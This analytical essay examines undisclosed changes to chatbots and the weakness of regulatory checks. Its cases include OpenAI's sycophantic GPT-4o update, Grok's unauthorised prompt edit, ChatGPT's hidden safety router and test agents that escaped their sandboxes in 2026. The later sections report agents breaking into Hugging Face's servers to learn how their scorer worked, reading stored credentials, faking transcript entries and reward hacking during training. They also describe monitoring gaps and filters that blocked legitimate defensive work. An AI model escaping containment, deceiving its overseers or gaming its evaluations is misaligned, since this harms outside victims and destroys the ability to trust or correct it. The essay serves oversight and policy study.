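In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote about the prompt edit before OpenAI explained it on 2 May.

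Users could see the flattery, but not how it had got through testing. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked good on its own, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

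Before release, the model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model based on the users' ratings and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

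The public knows about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to disclose them after an embarrassing week. Its account mentions no regulator. If the update had been slightly less flattering, users might have tolerated it, and the doubts would probably have stayed private. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

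### Grok's night-time edit

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they hadn't asked. The next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the edit had bypassed xAI's review process.

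It was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee, and the company reversed the change once users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The February change is more worrying for oversight than the obvious one in May, because an answer that omits a source looks much like one from a model that never found it.

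xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's prompts with a log of changes. It also promised stricter checks on edits and a team to watch for problems around the clock. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies it checked that made their system prompts public.

A published prompt is useful only if it matches the one that is running. An employee who can avoid the review could also skip the publishing step, unless software publishes the live prompt automatically. Even when an edit is known, its effects can be unclear. Around the time of the May edit, Grok produced output questioning the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit was responsible.

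### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

On 27 September, users reported that some of their messages were going to a model that OpenAI had never announced. Its name appeared as "gpt-5-chat-safety" in technical data sent with the answers. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Turley said the router handled "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider scope than in the earlier announcement. He added that it switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

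If the test started after the announcement, it ran for at most 25 days before users exposed it. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't tell people when it switched models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that even paying customers couldn't turn the router off.

The best-known outside analysis of what triggered the router is *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), written by a pseudonymous user. Lex examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. A plain request to "distil" the last reply stayed with the chosen model, while a similar request that praised Nexus by name went to the safety model. Lex calls this evidence "irrefutable", but it is weaker than that. Lex also argues that the routing could breach Australian consumer law.

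The exchanges suggest that ChatGPT switched models for at least some cheerful messages. They come from one user and one persona, so they can't show how often this happened to other people. The router may also have reacted to earlier messages in the conversation. Sending both versions of the request 50 times in fresh conversations would have been a much better test.

OpenAI then updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. It published the details on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reported a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. For the 24 days in between, the published system card described an older version of the model.

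OpenAI has also disclosed a hidden layer without first being caught. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying moments in earlier chats, which ChatGPT may use in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI explained what the notes are for and said it keeps them only for a limited time. A company can evidently tell users that such a layer exists without publishing its exact triggers.

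### Meta's rulebook

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed false medical information and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

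Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, reports that Meta removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to share the new version. The story doesn't say when Meta adopted the rules, so outsiders can't tell from it how long they had applied.

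The leak showed that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved rules that let its chatbots flirt with teenagers. The Wall Street Journal had already reported such conversations, but without the leak, Meta could have blamed them on a failed filter. Testing a chatbot, however carefully, can't show outsiders who approved its rules.

US senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots, and relied on Reuters for his account of the document. A senator's letter can embarrass a company, but it isn't backed by penalties, as a regulator's request for information is.

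Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found it frustrating, because rulebooks like this are some of the best documentation of how these systems should behave. A regulator with the rulebook could test whether a chatbot follows it, and could also object to the rules themselves.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In an expanded complaint filed in October, they accused the company of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, according to TIME (2025). A complaint presents only one side's case, so its claims need to be sorted by the evidence behind them.

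#### Testing before release

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch the model on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The one-week claim rests on press reports. The complaint also quotes former employees, including William Saunders, who described safety work as "rushed and not very solid".

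Several people who worked at OpenAI describe the same pressure to ship, but general complaints about haste don't show which tests the company dropped. In its reply to the court, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. A dated list of the tests, with the configuration and results of each, would do much to settle the dispute.

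#### Short tests and long conversations

The most useful figures in the complaint come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in tests with single prompts, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

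The gap could have more than one cause. If a model handles each message correctly 99% of the time and one bad answer fails the whole conversation, it would pass about 74% of 30-message conversations (0.99^30), even if its safeguards never weakened. The longer tests may also have used harder questions. Still, OpenAI wrote on the day the family first sued that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

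#### Flags without action

Raine and Raine also say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. They say it gave a score of zero to a photograph showing he was in danger, which he sent shortly before his death. If this is right, the classifier worked on most of the evidence, but nothing downstream acted on its output. A developer could report excellent accuracy for such a classifier and still leave users unprotected. To confirm this account, a court would need OpenAI's logs, which would show whether the system raised the flags at the time or someone scored the messages later.

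The family's claim about changed rules is easier to check, because OpenAI published the rules. Its 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the subjects to refuse. The Model Spec, the public rulebook that replaced them in May 2024, told ChatGPT to listen, encourage people to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents say OpenAI made the change to keep users engaged. The published rules don't show whether that was the motive, and cutting off a person in crisis could also do harm.

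#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). By December, the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

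### Lawsuits in 2026

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her seizure medicine before she died in February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family uses OpenAI's Model Spec against the company. Under the Model Spec, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. OpenAI said it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered in court.

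The record of what the chatbot wrote is better in the Wan case than in the Raine case because New York Times journalists went through more than 270,000 messages, according to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*. The record still contains little about how OpenAI tested the model. That may change, because one judge in San Francisco is handling the California cases over ChatGPT together, so a single order to produce test records could serve many families. Realtid also reports that eight US states sued OpenAI about two weeks before the Wan family did.

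Some of the newer suits may be weak. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

### The traces each layer leaves

A company can change a prompt or a routing rule within hours and reverse it just as quickly. Someone who first examined Grok a week after the May edit would have found nothing unusual. Users discovered the ChatGPT router because the technical data happened to name the model, and OpenAI could have removed that label. If it had, statistical tests for model substitution might still have raised suspicions, but they work poorly without access to the weights.

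Changes in post-training are harder to hide, because they alter answers for everyone who uses the model. Millions of people could notice that GPT-4o's answers had become more flattering, but none of them could have worked out that a score based on thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Changes to a filter may be the hardest to notice. Users complain when a filter starts blocking harmless questions, but people who benefit when it starts missing dangerous ones have no reason to report it.

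### Which reporting duty would have caught each case

| Case | Duty that would have caught it | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | File the release decision, with any dissent, for each update that changes behaviour | EU Model Report, though the developer judges whether an update requires a new one |
| Grok's prompt | Keep an automatic, dated log of the live prompt | EU Model Report includes the prompt, but not every later edit |
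| ChatGPT router | Tell users about each switch and keep a routing log | No clear requirement in the EU Code |
| Meta's rulebook | Hand over the rules used in training | EU request for information, if the rules bear on compliance |
| Raine | Report results for long conversations, and deaths linked to the product | EU reports of serious incidents |

Most of these duties would have taken little work, since the companies already had the documents or could have generated them with software. The log for Grok would need to be automatic because xAI could not have reported an edit that its managers didn't know about. Anthropic's Fable 5 app already labels answers from a substitute model, so notices about switching are practical.

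A duty to report deaths would work less well, because a company can report only the deaths it hears about. The Raines learned about their son's conversations by searching his devices. A case like his probably wouldn't count under California's narrow definition of an incident.

The frontier AI laws are also poorly suited to obtaining Meta's rulebook, because they deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A consumer protection or child safety agency would more naturally request it. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, 18 months before the EU Act's deadline for older models.

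### Reasons for quiet changes

Companies sometimes have good reason to act first and explain later. When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night, waiting to write an announcement would have left users with the faulty version for longer. Announcing a jailbreak before fixing it would be worse. A company can also reasonably keep secret exactly what triggers the rerouting of conversations that show distress.

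These reasons justify a short delay, or leaving out some details, but they don't explain most of the silence in the five cases. OpenAI said it hadn't announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. That expectation came from a review that had missed the problem, so it was a poor basis for deciding what users needed to know. OpenAI had already announced its general plan for the router, and a notice on each switched message would have revealed little more to anyone trying to evade the router.

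### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These cases show that hidden changes happen, but not how common they are or how many do harm. Suppose a company makes 200 unannounced changes in a year, and ten are harmful. If outsiders discover half of the harmful changes and 2% of the other 190, they will learn of five harmful changes and about four others. More than half of the known changes will be harmful, compared with 5% of all changes.

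The time it took to discover these cases is also misleading. Users exposed the router within weeks, but a change that has gone unnoticed for three years can't appear in any list of cases. These products also don't represent everything that frontier developers make. Huge numbers of people use ChatGPT and Grok and post screenshots of strange answers, whereas few people see how a biology filter behaves or which model a company's own engineers are using.

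Safeguards that work leave even less evidence. If ChatGPT persuades someone in distress to call a friend, no one sues and no newspaper reports it. OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times became public only because his parents sued. To compare successes with failures, a regulator would need figures for all conversations that should have triggered a safeguard, and only the company can count those.

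## What the 2026 incidents and official inquiries revealed

Even developers sometimes don't know how many failures they have had. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the attack had ended. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found three break-ins by its Claude models. The European Commission questioned both firms, but in November the commissioner responsible said that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

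### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open route to the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

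The agents got out of their sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

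Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company described an attack by autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. It had already informed law enforcement. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then used an open-weight model instead.

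OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing their records.

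| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | 6 before |
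| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | 4 before |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | The public learns of the attack, but not whose agents carried it out | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| By 21 July | The European Commission learns of it from OpenAI | At most 10 after |
| 21 July | The public learns of OpenAI's role | 10 after |
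| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, according to a Reuters account in the Financial Express. OpenAI therefore probably told the Commission within about a day of making the connection itself.

Ten days passed before the public learned of OpenAI's role, and OpenAI itself did not know of it for the first nine. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened those nine days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring might have, and so might a faster way for victims to compare records with AI developers.

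After that, details came slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI's full account came 36 days after its first announcement. Investigators needed some of that time to work out what more than a thousand agents had done, but the company could have published the date of the attack much sooner.

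### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had three chances to discover the problem before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies two of them, the late-May observation and the June alert. In June, responders traced the alert to agents using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

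The third chance came on 5 July, when the security team found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared service. The team rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. Other employees had known about it for up to six weeks.

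If a regulator had asked those leaders on 6 July whether agents in separate tests could communicate, they might well have said no in good faith. The regulator would then have remained uninformed because of a gap in knowledge inside the company, which a duty to answer truthfully would not have closed.

#### A monitor pointed elsewhere

OpenAI already had a system for reading its models' chains of thought, but applied it mainly to staff who used models for coding and less to research tests. One of the company's main safety layers was therefore largely missing from experiments in which OpenAI had deliberately removed other protections.

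OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Küsters is much less optimistic about this kind of monitoring, arguing in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting misconduct in one record is different from raising a useful alert across millions. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

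In June, OpenAI's on-call staff did not act on an alert. OpenAI has since set a rule for severe alerts: if the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it.

#### A test with impossible questions

The test's design also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents given impossible tasks kept working and tried riskier methods.

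OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that models had increasingly cheated by probing the computer systems around them, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The company had the records before July but had not searched them in this way. A regulator could not have learned of either problem from an ordinary test report, which would give the model's score and the hours it ran. It would have been more useful to ask how many tasks no model had ever solved, and what the agents did when they failed.

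### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, and announced them on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, three to four months before the announcement.

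If Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, it knew about the breaches for at most nine days before telling the public. The Commission learned of them during that time. As with OpenAI, most of the delay between the breaches and their disclosure came before the developer knew about them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it might not have found the breaches that summer if a competitor hadn't had a worse one.

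OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas in Anthropic's tests a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude was supposed to be attacking a simulation but had access to real systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* traces the error to Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests with Anthropic and has also assessed Astra's hacking skills.

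Outside testers are supposed to make a developer's safety claims more reliable, but in this incident Irregular's equipment exposed strangers to harm. A regulator should therefore ask who checks that a contractor's tests are isolated and who watches the network while they run. The developer may not know unless its contract requires the contractor to tell it. The incident doesn't show that Irregular's test scores are wrong.

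### The German wiki

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

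He would not say when the report arrived. The law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI complied. Publishing it would not help an attacker or a competitor, but in this case the regulator itself withheld it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

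### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited three researchers from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They returned for clarification after their first draft raised questions about the data, and OpenAI gave them fuller records after their second draft pointed out gaps. By the end they had worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. A regulator that sends one letter and receives one reply would miss the information these exchanges produced.

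OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate, excluding the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of the models, which they value at roughly $400,000.

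They also admit that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Contracts rarely mention this pressure. A regulator with a right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it and did not check its claims. The two accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents searching online for solutions as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI agrees in its summary that most agents had the right answer and kept going because they expected a second check, which OpenAI's version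 of the scorer didn't make.

This difference affects the remedy. If agents break in to steal answers, a developer can keep the answers off the internet. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were looking for how they would be scored. Reports from late July, such as one in Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. An official who acted on those reports might have demanded the wrong fix.

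### The EU's first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests later that month. Published accounts disagree about the date and about who received which questions.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right for the first requests, because two news outlets were already reporting them on 26 August. Mätzler's firm also represents AI companies in the EU, so he was better placed to know when the letters arrived. The later date may be a mistake or refer to a further batch.

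Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety, security and training. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, links that number to questions about copyright. Mondaq also links the number to copyright, and adds that those companies had not published the required summaries of their training data.

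These accounts are consistent if Borak's figure covers the whole exercise. In that case, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a smaller group, the developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. Mätzler also describes extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission has not published the names or number of companies in the smaller group.

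Virkkunen described four subjects to Euractiv:

| Subject | What the Commission asked | What would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model | Access logs; results of attempted break-ins |
| Outside evaluators | How much access developers give them | Contracts; the versions and records supplied |
| Advice | What developers do with outside safety recommendations | A dated list of recommendations and responses |
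| Use after release | How developers monitor it | Alerts, staff decisions and the time each took |

The Commission did not request the records in the third column. Without records like these, a developer could answer most of the questions by describing its policies. OpenAI could truthfully have described its chain-of-thought monitoring in June, even though the monitoring didn't cover the tests that went wrong.

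Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them, which suggests that it used the letters to fill gaps in its knowledge. But the questions don't prove that the Commission lacked the answers. Officials may also ask for something they already have in a Model Report, so that a misleading answer can lead to a fine. The Commission might also have been asking companies that hadn't signed the Code of Practice.

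The four subjects Virkkunen mentioned also leave out the isolation of internal tests and how often filters block legitimate work. Such blocking had just slowed down Hugging Face's investigators.

### The follow-up questions

In October, the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx's summary of the same report says the Commission considered the information the companies had provided voluntarily insufficient.

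It sent both companies more questions on Friday 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, which draws on an interview with Virkkunen a few days later, lists what the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had occurred;
- which of them had occurred in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

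Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. OpenAI had published evidence of this for Astra two months earlier.

Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic but had no overall view, and that it had sometimes learned of cases from the press. According to ECO's account of the same interview, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. At that point, 108 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still asking for a basic count.

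Her explanation is believable, given how both companies found their incidents. But a developer that knew about an incident and was slow to report it could also claim not to have known. To check such a claim, officials need to know when the first internal alert came, as well as when the developer reported the incident. OpenAI has published the dates of its internal alerts, but Commission officials told reporters only that they had heard from the company before its public disclosure.

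According to KultureGeek, the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. It isn't clear whether that count includes the August letters. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings or found a breach.

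Part of the case may depend on whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models, which lawyers dispute. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because it arose from such a test. The research model, which did most of the damage, was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, as the business association DIGITAL SME points out. Sol's agents repeated part of the attack and copied private test data into a public data set. The Commission could therefore start with Sol, where its legal position looks stronger, and ask about the research model as part of the same events.

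### Inquiries in the United States

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, in late August, according to Axios, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. A preservation request can stop a company from deleting routine logs before anyone knows which ones matter, though it doesn't give officials access to them. It may be one of the most useful steps available for incidents that come to light months later.

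The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also conducting an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce those demands. It usually deals with unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better placed to examine whether a company's safety claims were true than to decide how well the company should have isolated its tests.

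### What the developers did voluntarily

Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before it could fine them for staying silent. OpenAI published embarrassing details, including its staff's decision to let the test continue in June, and let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own investigation. Anthropic searched a very large archive for failures that nobody else had publicly linked to the company.

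These disclosures gave the public a fuller account than any regulator had published. But they also meant that, as DIGITAL SME observed, almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident came from the company responsible. The main other source was Hugging Face, which detected the attack and kept its own record of more than 17,000 events. Most organisations would be less able to do that. If the agents had broken into a small firm with no security team, OpenAI might have learned much later where they had been.

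Openness about a serious incident also doesn't show how a company treats minor ones. By 21 July, Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack and held records that pointed to OpenAI, so it would have been risky for OpenAI to stay silent. Anthropic's case is better evidence of candour, since no victim had publicly accused it.

### What a written answer cannot prove

OpenAI's technical report states that staff had reported all copies of the research model's family shut down by 23 July. On 29 July, they found and stopped another version. If the Commission had asked OpenAI on 24 July whether it had shut down every copy, an answer of "yes" would have been honest but incorrect.

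Incident counts have the same weakness. Anthropic found three in about 140,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000, but that rate depends on how well it searched. An official who read 1,000 random runs to check it would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three, since 1 − (1 − 1,000/140,000)³ is about 0.02. The official would have to read about 29,000 runs to have a 50% chance.

A better check would be for the company to hide ten known escapes among the records and see how many its reviewers find. If they found eight, the three real incidents they found would suggest a total of about four. The planted cases would have to be realistic, because reviewers could find obvious ones and still miss an escape that looked like normal work.

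The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such false entries, though all on a small scale. When agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. An official who asks for an agent's transcript should therefore also ask for network records that the agent couldn't have changed, and compare both with the records of the victim, the contractor or the cloud provider.

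All this takes so much work that the three researchers at OpenAI had to leave much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Commission would have had the same difficulty if the company had sent it every transcript on the first day.

### Whether the powers are working

The EU has used its powers to get answers from AI companies. Virkkunen told DN that all the companies had replied to the August requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports. The Commission also asked better questions, moving from general ones about monitoring to specific ones about which models had escaped. As its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office announced 38 additional staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

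There is much less evidence that the Commission can check what companies tell it. Four months after its powers began, it had not announced an evaluation of any model involved in the incidents. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Four months is a short time for a new enforcement body with a difficult first case, so the lack of an announced evaluation is better evidence that the system is untested than that it has failed.

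The type of request the Commission used may have slowed its inquiry. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission can also make a more formal request by decision. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The second request gives companies a fair chance to respond, but an uncooperative company could use it to gain time.

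Formal proceedings would be most useful if the Commission used them to collect documents written at the time instead of asking for more explanations. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To decide that, officials would need to know what each company expected before its agents escaped. For OpenAI, the best evidence would be its risk assessment for ExploitGym, the staff's notes on the 27 June alert and any record of the decision to resume testing on 7 July, because an answer written in November would reflect what the company had learned since.
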